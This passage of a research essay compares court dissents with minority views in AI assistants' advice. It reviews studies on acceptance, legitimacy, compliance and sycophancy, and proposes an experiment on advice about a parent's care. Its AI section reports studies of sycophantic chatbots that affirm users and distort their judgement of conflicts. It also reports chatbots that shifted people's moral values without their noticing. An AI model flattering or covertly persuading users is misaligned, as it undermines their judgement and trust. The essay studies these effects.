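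A disagreement left out of the constitution can still enter training through raters' preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied cases where people comparing AI responses preferred different ones. Most of these disagreements came from unclear tasks or differing tastes in style rather than careless ratings. Standard reward models, which score responses during training, failed to account for these disagreements. If raters disagree about the care home in the same way, the model receives conflicting signals with no label to explain them.

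To test the objection, researchers could train one copy of a model on the primary text alone and another on the whole provision, then give both the same family situations many times. If the second copy's recommendations varied more, the minority text would be causing the inconsistency that critics fear.

### A way to avoid deciding

A developer could also use contested status to avoid taking a position. It could mark its rules on immigration, abortion and assisted dying as contested, then let each business customer choose the text it likes. Beltoft and colleagues try to keep the status rare by placing the burden of proof on whoever requests it and having the committee regularly review every contested provision.

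However, their simulated committee gives developers considerable power over the label. A provision is labeled contested if at least half the members vote for the label, and developers hold exactly half the seats, so they could apply it without a single citizen's support if they all voted together. The researchers found that giving developers 75% of the seats protected the constitution almost completely from malicious citizens, but they acknowledge that this would reduce citizens' power. A larger developer share also offers no protection against developers who misuse the label. Beltoft and colleagues concede that a committee could collect citizens' arguments and ignore them, which is hard to prevent by design.

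An evasive developer might find underdetermined status even more convenient than contested status, because the three requirements apply only to contested provisions and an underdetermined one doesn't have to record anyone's view. The procedure could require whoever proposes underdetermined status to explain why the decision must wait, who will make it and what the model should do until then. Contested provisions could likewise require a line about use, so a developer that called the care-home rule contested would still have to publish the advice the daughter will get in the meantime.

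## Whether dissent weakens acceptance of court decisions

Learned Hand predicted that people who see judges disagree will feel free to ignore them. Much of the argument over what an AI assistant should disclose depends on whether something like this prediction is true. Political scientists have tested versions of it on courts since the 1980s. Their results concern binding judgments, while separate experiments have studied advice from AI systems.

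Hand's warning combines three outcomes that researchers measure separately. Acceptance concerns a single ruling. American surveys usually ask whether a decision should be final or whether someone should try to get it changed, so a person can accept a ruling and still dislike it. Legitimacy, which political scientists call diffuse support, concerns the court itself. They measure it by asking, for example, whether the country should abolish the court if it kept making unpopular decisions. Compliance is whether the losing side obeys the ruling. Hand worried about compliance, but most of the evidence is about acceptance, which a survey can measure in a few minutes.

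### Two predictions about the losing side

Hand's prediction assumes that a split makes a ruling look less like something the law required. *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (Salamone 2011) cites research showing that some Americans believe a divided decision carries less legal weight than a unanimous one, although a five-to-four judgment binds the parties just as firmly.

The opposite prediction comes from procedural justice, the idea that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when the process seems fair. Most of the research behind it concerns people who have dealt with a police officer or a judge in person, and it suggests that they care about having a say and being treated with respect and neutrality. A dissent could give the losing side some of this without personal contact, because it shows that at least one judge found their argument convincing. Salamone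 gives this as the reason a dissent might help a court. Winners already have what they wanted, so any benefit should appear mainly among the losers.

Researchers disagreed early on about whether procedure matters for a supreme court, which few citizens ever deal with. In 1989 the political scientist James Gibson analysed a survey about an unpopular political group's right to demonstrate. He concluded that people's views of how fairly the US Supreme Court makes decisions had no influence on whether they accepted its ruling. Tyler and Rasinski (1991), in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, reanalysed his data with a model that allowed for indirect effects, and rejected that conclusion. For instance, people who think the procedure is fair might come to trust the Court and then accept what it decides. But a survey can't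 easily show which came first, since people may call a court's procedures fair because they like its rulings. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each person reads.

### American experiments

The political scientist Thomas Marshall compared opinion polls from before and after 18 US Supreme Court decisions and reported in 1987 that unanimity made no significant difference. He could easily have missed an effect, because only two of them were unanimous.

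Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005), in *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, ran an experiment with a representative national sample. They asked people what should happen to the ballots from Florida's disputed vote in the 2000 presidential election, then described an imaginary decision to do the opposite. Some participants read that the decision had split along party lines, and others read that it was nearly unanimous. The level of agreement made little difference to whether participants accepted the decision.

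The divided version of the story was also the partisan version, so the experiment did not test dissent alone. The fictional dispute also closely resembled *Bush v. Gore*, about which many Americans already had firm opinions. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott made this second criticism in 2009 and chose subjects less tied to a particular time, namely abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy. Their participants read mock newspaper reports of Supreme Court rulings, which randomly varied in which side won, whether the Court followed precedent, and whether it was unanimous or split by the narrowest margin.

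Unanimity increased support on all three subjects, but later accounts differ over whose. According to *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, the effect extended to people who disagreed with the ruling. Salamone reports it only for people already inclined to agree with the Court. He also notes that all the participants were political science students at one Californian university, and that they were told about the vote and the treatment of precedent together. A unanimous court may make a different impression when it overrules precedent than when it follows it.

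In Salamone's experiment, 600 people from across the United States read one-sentence reports of three invented Supreme Court rulings. One ruling concerned whether states may ban same-sex unions, an issue on which about 70% of participants had strong views. About half had strong views on the second issue, whether employers may read messages on company phones, and only about a quarter on the third, whether people in a contract dispute must try mediation before they sue. Versions of each report differed only in who won and in the vote, which was unanimous, eight to one, five to four or not mentioned.

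The reported vote made no difference to how people judged the ruling on same-sex unions, but large majorities increased acceptance in contract disputes. Among people who had opposed the result beforehand, 29% accepted the ruling when the report did not mention a vote. Acceptance was about 17 percentage points higher when the Court was unanimous and about 18 points higher when one justice dissented. A five-to-four vote raised it by 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

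The ruling on company phones produced the result that people usually cite in favour of dissent. Among opponents, acceptance rose from 32% with no vote mentioned to 46% with a five-to-four vote, but this difference was not significant either. It became significant only after Salamone corrected for chance differences between the groups by matching, a method that compares people who are alike in characteristics such as age, politics and support for the Court. The estimated benefit then grew to about 30 points, whether one justice dissented or four did.

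A benefit that doubles after a statistical adjustment needs a second experiment to confirm it. Each group had roughly 65 people. At that size, a difference has to reach about 17 points to count as significant, so any effect that passes the test will look large. Salamone also made 36 comparisons, testing three kinds of vote against no vote for three rulings, among supporters and opponents, on both agreement and acceptance. Chance alone would make about two of them significant at the usual 5% level. He found three significant differences before matching and four after it.

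None of the votes changed whether opponents agreed with a ruling once he had matched the groups. He found effects only on acceptance, so at most the vote made people more willing to accept a decision they still thought was wrong. In another experiment, on federal appeals court rulings, he found no effect of division.

### The Norwegian experiment

Norway's Supreme Court is a useful comparison because it has a long record of open dissent but is much less politicized than the American court. An independent board ranks the candidates for each vacancy, and as of 2019, when Bentsen described the system, the government had never changed the board's ranking. Newspapers have traditionally given the court little attention.

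He put three invented rulings to 1,085 members of a national panel in late 2016. The most controversial concerned whether the children of people living in Norway illegally could stay if the authorities deported their parents. The public was almost evenly divided, with 39% in favour and 44% against. The other two concerned employers reading messages on work phones and neighbours having to try mediation before going to court over things like hedges. Participants first learned that five justices usually decide a case. Then they read that the court had ruled unanimously, that it had ruled by three votes to two, or simply that it had ruled. They rated how acceptable each decision would be.

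The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower acceptance was than among people who learned nothing about the vote. The American figures were calculated before matching. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Invented ruling | Whose acceptance | Unanimous | One dissent | Narrowest majority | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex unions, US | Opponents | +2 | −3 | +3 | Salamone |
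| Company phones, US | Opponents | +9 | +14 | +14 | Salamone |
| Contract disputes, US | Opponents | +17* | +18* | +9 | Salamone |
| Children of deported parents, Norway | Everyone | +5 | – | +9* | Bentsen |
| Work phones, Norway | Everyone | under +2 | – | +4 | Bentsen |
| Quarrels between neighbours, Norway | Everyone | +5 | – | +4 | Bentsen |

Bentsen concludes that dissent increased acceptance of the asylum ruling, which is true in comparison with people who heard nothing about the vote. But a court deciding whether to publish a dissent needs to compare a visible split with apparent unanimity, and acceptance differed by only about 4 points between those two groups. With around 350 people in each group, chance could easily produce that gap. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a split does much harm, but it doesn't show that a split is better than unanimity.

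Nearly every figure in the table is positive. Mentioning any vote may make an invented ruling sound more like one from a real court. If so, part of the 9 points is not due to disagreement.

Bentsen attributes the asylum result to procedural justice, although he did not ask participants whether they thought the process was fair. Under that theory, losers should have responded to the split more than winners, but he found no significant difference between them. He suggests that when the public is polarised, people may expect judges to be divided too, and want evidence that the court considered both sides. Alternatively, the asylum question may have been less divisive than American disputes over abortion or same-sex marriage, which would make it more like the company phones in Salamone's experiment.

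People's earlier opinions affected their acceptance of a ruling far more than the vote did. Among participants who heard nothing about the vote, acceptance of the asylum ruling was 53% lower for opponents than for supporters, and the gaps on the other two rulings were wider. Legitimacy also mattered. Among opponents of the asylum ruling, acceptance was almost 50% higher for people with the highest regard for the court than for those with the lowest. A respected court can therefore win acceptance for unpopular rulings, but Bentsen measured respect before anyone read about a vote, so his experiment can't show whether dissents raise or lower that respect over the years.

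### Even-handed reasoning inside one opinion

A court can also acknowledge the losing side within its main opinion. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, tested how much this helps. In their first experiment, 861 Americans watched police footage of a car chase that ended when an officer ran the driver off the road. In the second, 1,785 watched footage of a protest outside an abortion clinic. Each person then read a newspaper story with an extract from the court's opinion.

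The researchers randomly varied who won and how the court explained its decision. In the even-handed opinions, the court called the case difficult, restated the loser's argument and called it a good point, admitted that the winner had exaggerated, and mentioned deliberating at length. In the one-sided opinions, the court said that the answer was clear and that anyone would see the facts as it did.

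Robinson and Evans found that even-handed reasoning raised people's ratings of the decision's fairness by about 5% in the first experiment and 3% in the second, while agreeing with the outcome raised them by about 20% and 33%. Agreement with the outcome also clearly affected the legitimacy of courts, but reasoning style had no significant effect on it.

Robinson and Evans compared the even-handed opinion with a very dismissive one, which should have favoured even-handedness. They could not devise a neutral opinion of similar length, so part of the small benefit may reflect dislike of the dismissive opinion. However, participants answered questions about the opinion's tone correctly only about two-thirds of the time. Among those who had noticed the tone, the effect on perceived fairness was larger, but there was still no effect on legitimacy.

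In the chase experiment, even-handed reasoning increased acceptance of a disliked result more among very liberal participants than among conservatives. The clinic experiment did not show this pattern.

Robinson and Evans offer several explanations for why procedure mattered so little. They chose topics on which Americans' views are tied to their identities, and people who think an outcome is plainly wrong may take a polite explanation for pandering. Reading about a case also differs from standing in front of a judge who listens. Their participants had nothing personal at stake in the chase or the protest, whereas much of the earlier research surveyed people about their own cases.

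### How far a ruling moves opinion at all

*The Minimal, Parallel Modern Effect of Courts on Public Opinion* is a meta-analysis of 114 estimates from 21 experiments, run between 1981 and 2025 with 31,523 participants. It gives a sense of how large any effect of dissent could be, but only indirectly, because it mostly covers the influence of court decisions in general.

Estimates of the courts' influence fell as experiments became larger and more reliable. Since *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on campaign spending, the average effect has been 0.06 standard deviations. A shift of that size would raise public support for a policy from 50% to about 52%. When rulings had any effect, they moved Democrats and Republicans in the same direction.

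If a ruling moves opinion by two points, the vote count is unlikely to regularly move it by thirty. The older experiments probably found larger effects because their samples were small. The meta-analysis found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. It also found that how news organisations present a decision affects opinion more than the decision itself does.

### Dissents in the news

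Most people learn about rulings from the news, where divided rulings can get more prominent coverage. Salamone examined which Supreme Court decisions reached the front page of the *New York Times* between the 1953 and 1995 terms. After controlling for the subject of the case, whether the Court struck down a law, and whether the paper had covered the lawyers' arguments, he found that a five-to-four decision had an 18% chance of making the front page, compared with 10% for a similar unanimous decision.

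Divided rulings also attracted more criticism. Using editorials from the 1994 to 2004 terms, he estimated that a five-to-four decision would receive about 2.2 editorials in a group of leading newspapers and an eight-to-one decision about 1.2. Almost all the difference came from hostile editorials.

Zilis (2017), in *The Political Consequences of Supreme Court Consensus*, found a similar pattern in news coverage of prominent rulings from 1981 to 2007. He estimated that, among otherwise similar cases, 79% of the coverage of a unanimous decision would be favourable, compared with 58% for a five-to-four decision. He also estimated that words from the Court's opinion would make up about 8% of the coverage of a unanimous decision and 3% for a five-to-four one.

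Zilis tested whether the tone of news coverage matters to readers by giving people stories about *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), in which the Court ruled that a university that paid to print other student magazines could not refuse to pay for a religious one. The stories were identical except that supporters "praised" the decision in one and opponents "criticized" it in the other. People who read about praise supported the ruling more, and high regard for the Court increased support only in this group.

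*Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) shows how a dissent can fuel this process. The Court ruled 5–4 that a city could take people's property for private economic development. Before the decision, the *New York Times* had mostly treated the dispute as local news, and most legal scholars expected the city to win. Afterwards, 15 of the newspapers in Salamone's group published editorials, 13 of them critical. Reporters repeatedly quoted Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's warning in dissent that "all private property is now vulnerable". The following year, voters in eight states approved limits on such takings. Zilis contrasts *Kelo* with *Lingle v. Chevron*, a unanimous property decision from the same year that the public barely noticed.

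Taking homes for a private development would have angered many people even without a dissent, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of O'Connor's dissent. The larger studies have a similar weakness, because the cases that divide judges may be more controversial in ways the researchers did not measure. Zilis shows that divided rulings get worse coverage and, separately, that worse coverage reduces support, but he did not follow the same people from a real dissent, through the news, to a change of opinion.

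### Whether governments obey

In 1954, Chief Justice Earl Warren worked hard to make *Brown v. Board of Education* unanimous because he feared that a divided ruling against segregated schools would encourage resistance. Southern states resisted for years anyway. They might have resisted longer if the Court had split, but one case isn't enough to tell.

Two political scientists studied the records of two international courts that cannot force governments to obey. They expected a dissent to make it harder for groups pressing for a judgment to take effect to claim that the law was on their side, and to give opponents a respectable argument. In a House of Lords debate about *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), which concerned prisoners' right to vote, Lord Scott said he found the dissenting opinions far more convincing than the majority's. In 2015 one of Italy's highest courts treated dissents as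 one sign that a European human rights ruling might not rest on settled law.

The first of the two courts, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, works alongside the commission whose members are in dispute over separate votes. It orders governments to take specific steps, such as paying compensation or changing a law, and later checks whether they did. The researchers examined 1,272 of these orders, from 138 judgments against 21 countries, and found that governments had fully carried out 55% of them.

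After adjusting for differences between cases, the researchers estimated that the probability of full compliance was 0.24 when a judge had dissented from an order and 0.56 when the judges agreed. They did not count dissents in which a judge wanted a stronger order, since a government could not use these to argue for doing less.

Before the adjustment there was no significant difference. Most of the divided orders concerned money, and governments had paid 71% of the monetary orders in full but carried out only 24% of orders to change legislation. An unadjusted comparison therefore mixes easy orders with hard ones. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result then depends on having accounted for all the other factors that affect compliance.

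Several things make that doubtful. Only 80 orders were divided, and they came from 11 judgments against six countries. Most of the dissenters were temporary judges whom the accused government had appointed for the case. A government that appoints a judge and raises many objections may have been planning to resist all along. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica*, the dissent reflected a disagreement about whether life begins at conception, and that disagreement would probably have caused resistance even if the judges had been unanimous.

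The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor with a correlation of just 0.15 with both dissent and compliance, after the other adjustments, would make their estimate statistically insignificant. The strength of local opposition to a particular order could plausibly be such a factor. They therefore advise caution about calling the relationship causal.

The European Court of Human Rights provides a larger sample of 3,735 leading judgments up to June 2016, about 11% of which included a dissent in favour of the government. The researchers measured how long governments took to comply and again found that dissent was associated with worse compliance, though the effect was smaller.

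| Dissents in favour of the government | Estimated extra time to comply |
|---|---|
| At least one judge | About 5 months |
| At least one judge from another country | About 6 months |
| Three judges out of seven | About 8 months |
| Three out of the six judges from other countries | About 11 months |

Even the longest of these delays is modest compared with the median time to comply, which was about 51 months. The second and fourth rows leave out the judge from the accused country, who always sits on the panel and often sides with its government. Leaving that judge out did not weaken the relationship, so national loyalty alone does not explain it.

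The researchers also tried a stronger test of whether dissent slows compliance. Rotation or a lottery decides which other judges hear a case, so some cases happen to come before judges who dissent often. If governments complied more slowly in those cases too, the controversy of the case could not easily explain the delay. But the mix of judges did not predict dissent well enough for the researchers to trust the result. Simply comparing cases with and without dissents could also understate any delay that dissent causes, because judges who expect defiance may suppress their dissents in the cases where compliance will be slow.

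### How the results can all hold

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies looked at different people. Salamone and Bentsen asked members of the public about cases they had no part in. The compliance research is about governments that have just lost a case and may want a reason to delay. A three-to-two vote might reassure a citizen that the judges heard both sides, but also give a reluctant minister something to quote. The minister was already looking for an argument and can use this one even if few citizens change their minds.

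The importance of the issue could explain some differences among the experiments. When people care little about a question, as with mediation in contract disputes, they may defer to experts and take unanimity as a sign that the experts agree. When they care somewhat, they may value knowing that a judge took their side. When they feel very strongly, unanimity and dissent may both have no effect. This explanation fits Salamone's results, though he proposed much of it after seeing them. It fits the other experiments less well. Zink and his colleagues found that unanimity increased acceptance even on abortion, and in Norway the split seemed to matter most on the most divisive question. The samples are small and the effects uncertain, so some of the pattern may be noise.

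What people learn about a disagreement also varies. Salamone and Bentsen mentioned the vote in a few words and gave none of the dissenters' reasons. News readers may see a dissent's strongest lines beside an editorial attacking the majority. A bare vote count could be harmless, or even slightly reassuring, and the same split could still do damage once opponents of the ruling quote the dissent. Robinson and Evans's even-handed opinions come closer to giving people the losing argument, but in those opinions the court itself described the argument and then explained why it lost.

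The evidence on legitimacy is the thinnest. Robinson and Evans found no change in it after people read a single opinion, as one would expect if regard for a court builds slowly. Bentsen suggests that publishing dissents may strengthen a court over the long term, but says his one-off experiment can't establish this. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to find out, preferably in a country whose court had just begun to publish dissents, as Germany's did in 1970.

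## How people respond when an assistant shows disagreement

Researchers who study AI advice usually measure reliance, which is how often people follow a system's recommendations. People may rely on an AI too much or too little, so a fall in reliance isn't necessarily bad. Most experiments use factual questions, where researchers can count mistakes. Experiments on moral, political and personal questions mostly measure opinions and ratings instead.

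### A second model's dissent

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, showed 178 people 20 hotel reviews and asked which were genuine. A model labelled each review as real or fake and got 8 of them wrong. Participants saw one of four versions:

- the model's label alone
- the label with the words that supported it highlighted
- the label and its supporting words, followed by another model's opposite label and supporting words
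- the label, with the words for and against it highlighted in different colours

People who saw the second model's dissent copied the first model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only supporting words. They also copied them less often than people who saw one model's evidence for both sides. That comparison is the closest existing test of a separate dissent against a mixed answer. However, the dissent stated the opposite conclusion, while the mixed explanation only highlighted words supporting it. A minority view inside an assistant's answer would state its conclusion, so it might work better than the mixed explanation did.

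The dissent did not significantly change people's accuracy. If accuracy really stayed level, people who avoided some of the first model's 8 mistakes must also have rejected some of its 12 correct labels. People also reported less trust in the AI, which was reasonable here because the researchers had picked reviews on which the two models disagreed. The first model was right about only 60% of these, compared with 87% of reviews in general.

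Later experiments also found that showing disagreement doesn't reliably improve decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of AI advisers and found that a single dissenter partly relieved the pressure to conform, but disagreement did not necessarily make people more accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams answering questions switched to the AI's answer more readily and did better when two AIs agreed, but more often rejected help they should have taken when the AIs disagreed.

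*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment that split an AI's advice into the separate assessments behind it. People followed the advice more when the assessments agreed, but disagreement did not change their decisions, even though it was a useful sign that the AI might be wrong. This was possibly because nobody had told them what the disagreement meant. A sentence such as "some people would advise moving her" may need a similar explanation.

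### Doubt about a fact and disagreement about values

When two models give opposite answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, so a user has reason to trust each of them less. Disagreement on a contested value question may show only that people weigh the same facts differently, so the daughter shouldn't conclude from a minority view that the assistant has misjudged the risk from the gas cooker.

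Studies of factual uncertainty suggest that people could make this mistake. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) covers two experiments in which chatbots checked news headlines. When a chatbot called a headline "unverifiable", people generally trusted it less, whether it was true or false, although the change was not always significant. They seem to have treated missing evidence as evidence against the claim.

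People may also treat a range of answers as measurements to average. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), 48 participants examined an AI's data analysis, and some also saw what it would have found with other methods. Those who saw the alternatives ended up with beliefs closer to the middle of the range. They also took much longer and reported more mental effort, but there was only weak evidence that they became less certain. Moving towards the middle often makes sense for a numerical estimate, but the daughter has no similar reason to assume that a compromise between the care home and her mother's own home is best.

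Even good advisers often disagree about facts. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains that adding competent, independent advisers makes the majority more reliable but also makes disagreement more frequent. For example, if three such advisers are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, their majority is right about 90% of the time, yet they disagree on 48% of the questions. This kind of calculation doesn't work for value questions, because nobody can count how often each adviser has weighed safety and independence correctly.

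Few experiments directly compare factual claims with matters of opinion. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes one that varied how confident and detailed an AI's message was for both. But sounding unsure of an opinion is different from giving a firm opinion and explaining why others reject it.

### How one-sided advice shifts moral judgement

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) analysed answers from 1,269 Americans about a standard moral dilemma. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing the stranger, with or without an argument.

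When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger and gave arguments, 70% of participants judged it right, compared with 27% when it argued against pushing. When it gave the same advice without arguments, the figures were 77% and 23%. The arguments made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that the advice came from a human moral adviser.

If a recommendation influences people more than the reasons given for it, an assistant that recommends one option and carefully explains another may still move most users towards the one it recommends. But mentioning that others would recommend the opposite might be enough to weaken that influence. Krügel and colleagues did not test advice that included both sides, and people may weigh reasons more carefully when the decision concerns their own mother.

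A conversation's effect can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and other scenarios with a chatbot that did not. Only the first chatbot changed their ratings, and the change was larger two weeks later. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally convincing.

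*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, also found that chatbots arguing from one political standpoint changed attitudes. In the conversations, people with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while those with extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. That finding is exploratory, but it is a reason to test minority views separately on people who start with strong opinions.

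### Approval of balanced political answers

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of balanced and one-sided answers. The researchers asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on contested issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had each person rate four AI answers. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

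| Answer written by GPT-5.4 | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argued the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argued the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

People liked a balanced answer slightly less than one that argued their own side, and much more than one that argued the other side. If the two sides were equally large, an assistant that always argued one side would average 0.61, and one that gave balanced answers would average about 0.69. An assistant could do better only if it knew each user's politics and argued that user's side.

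Balance lowered approval more on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting that the other side was included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". But on average, people rated a balanced answer almost as fair as one that took their side.

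The balanced answers made no recommendation, so the results are more direct evidence for withholding a verdict than for recommending one option and adding a minority view. Participants also had no decision to make, because they rated answers to other people's questions.

Stanford's business school describes a related study in which people were more likely to trust neutrally worded answers and to consider using the models that wrote them. Andrew Hall, one of the study's researchers, cautions that an answer can seem neutral to users and still be factually wrong.

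A reputation for taking sides can also weaken an assistant's factual corrections. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots challenged people's misconceptions about political and economic issues. When the researchers led participants to see the chatbot as biased, those participants found it less persuasive, trusted AI chatbots less and were less willing to repeat the exercise.

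### What users like and what helps them

A user's approval is a poor guide to whether an answer helped. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI that affirmed users' views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, and a challenging one that gave counterarguments. After trying all three, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with the affirming AI. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

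In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI, users of an affirming AI found their conversations more helpful than did users of a neutral AI that offered several perspectives. They also felt more inclined to act on the advice. However, they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, which is some evidence that hearing other views doesn't leave people confused, although some in the neutral group may have been less inclined to act because they found it harder to decide.

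Affirmation can also distort how people judge a conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who talked to an affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a non-affirming version, and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality. The affirming AI mentioned the other person's perspective less, which may explain part of the effect. But the two versions also differed in whether they endorsed the user's behaviour, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of mentioning that perspective.

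Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, similarly found that people rated an assistant lower when it judged claims independently. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the version that judged claims on their merits as less respectful and satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary version. People's confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version.

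The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinion. Lower confidence may be an improvement for someone who had ignored a good objection, but the researchers could not check this. They also could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it. An assistant could avoid some of this dislike by describing a minority view warmly, without telling users they are wrong.

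However, users don't want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their decision. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also improved accuracy on tasks with correct answers.

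The decisions converged more when the AI voiced a larger share of opposing arguments. The researchers didn't assign that share at random, so it may not have caused the difference. They did randomly assign some people to a more flattering version. It produced less convergence, and people found it less useful and enjoyable. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the deliberately flattering versions earned no better ratings than the ordinary one. Existing assistants may already be about as agreeable as most users want.

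Where developers place another view also affects whether people read it. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants saw one AI interpretation of a poem and could click buttons to read two more. Many never clicked. Those who read several interpretations wrote better ones of their own but enjoyed the task less. More diligent participants may have been more likely to click, so the experiment doesn't prove that the extra interpretations helped. It does suggest that many people won't read a minority view if they have to click a button to see it.

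### Users and litigants

With both courts and AI assistants, people's existing opinions matter more than the form of the answer. Whether people agreed with a court's ruling affected their judgements far more than a reported vote or even-handed reasoning did. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, approval depended mostly on whether an answer took the reader's side. The experiments on AI give no more support than the court studies do to the idea that visible disagreement generally destroys trust.

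A dissent may console the losing side in court, but a user has usually lost nothing, so the comparison is limited. The daughter's position resembles a losing litigant's only if the assistant recommends against what she was hoping to do.

Settings where people risk being overruled are closer to a court. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups that made decisions with an AI playing devil's advocate. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing, while another doubted that the AI was worth the mental effort. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), people gave 7.6 out of 10 to direct discussion, 6.9 to a process in which AI agents represented the participants, and 6.1 to a single AI. Having a say may have mattered more to them than seeing disagreement.

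Researchers found that governments delayed complying when they lost cases on which the judges were divided. An assistant's user can also ask again and doesn't have to comply, so those delays have no direct counterpart. The closest parallel is a relative who has already made up his mind and quotes the minority view in a family argument.

### The missing experiment

Existing experiments do not settle whether an assistant should add a minority view to its advice or present it as a separate dissent. Reingold and colleagues compared similar formats on a factual task, and Stray and colleagues used value questions but gave no recommendation. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chat interfaces by Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers usually use automated measures or expert ratings to test AI systems designed to show many views, and rarely test them with ordinary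 users.

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who are deciding about a parent's care. Participants would rank safety, independence and the burden on relatives, say which way they were leaning, then read one of four randomly assigned replies.

| Reply | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Advice alone | A recommendation and its reasons |
| Longer advice | The same, plus practical details as long as the minority view |
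| Minority view inside | The same recommendation, with the opposing case in the same text |
| Separate dissent | The same recommendation, with the identical opposing case under its own heading |

The longer advice would show whether any effect comes from the extra text alone. Both replies with an opposing case would use the same words and differ only in presentation. The researchers should tell participants that one model wrote everything, because thinking there was a second adviser could change how they respond. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did.

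The assistant should advise half the participants to keep the parent at home and the other half to move the parent. Researchers could then compare participants whose leaning the assistant supported with those whose leaning it rejected, much as court studies compare winners and losers. Adding similar replies about a factual dispute, such as how many accidents an alarm prevents, would show whether people mistake disagreement about values for doubt about facts.

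Ratings of trust and satisfaction would not be enough, so the researchers should also ask participants to explain the best case against their choice. The explanations should be graded by people who don't know which reply each participant read. The researchers could then introduce a new fact, such as the parent starting to wander at night, and check whether participants reconsider their choice in a way that fits how they ranked their values. Three months later, they could ask participants what they did and whether they regret it.

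If about half the people accept the advice when it appears alone, the experiment would need about 1,570 people for each reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. That is roughly 6,300 people for the care question, fewer than Stray and colleagues recruited.

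## Whether dissents change later law, and what an assistant's could change

Charles Evans Hughes hoped that dissents would help later courts correct mistakes. Some of the best-known opinions in American law are dissents whose position eventually became law, but later courts ignore most dissents. An AI assistant's minority views could have a lasting effect only if they reached someone able to change its rules, so it matters how the successful dissents reached people who could change the law.

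### Dissents whose side later won

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required railways to carry black and white passengers in separate coaches. The majority said that if black people felt insulted by this, it was only because they chose to see it that way. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, replied that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep black people out of coaches that white people used. In 1954 the Court ruled unanimously in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools. According to the Washington Examiner's *Justice Harlan's Constitution*, the *New York Times* announced that the words of Harlan's "lonely dissent" had become part of the law of the land.

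The Court reached Harlan's result 58 years after his dissent, but largely without his reasons. In *Ackerman's Brown* (2014), the law professor Randall Kennedy points out that Chief Justice Earl Warren's opinion never cites the dissent. Warren wanted the opinion to be short, unemotional and "above all, non-accusatory", so he left out Harlan's main point, that white officials had segregated black people to assert their own superiority.

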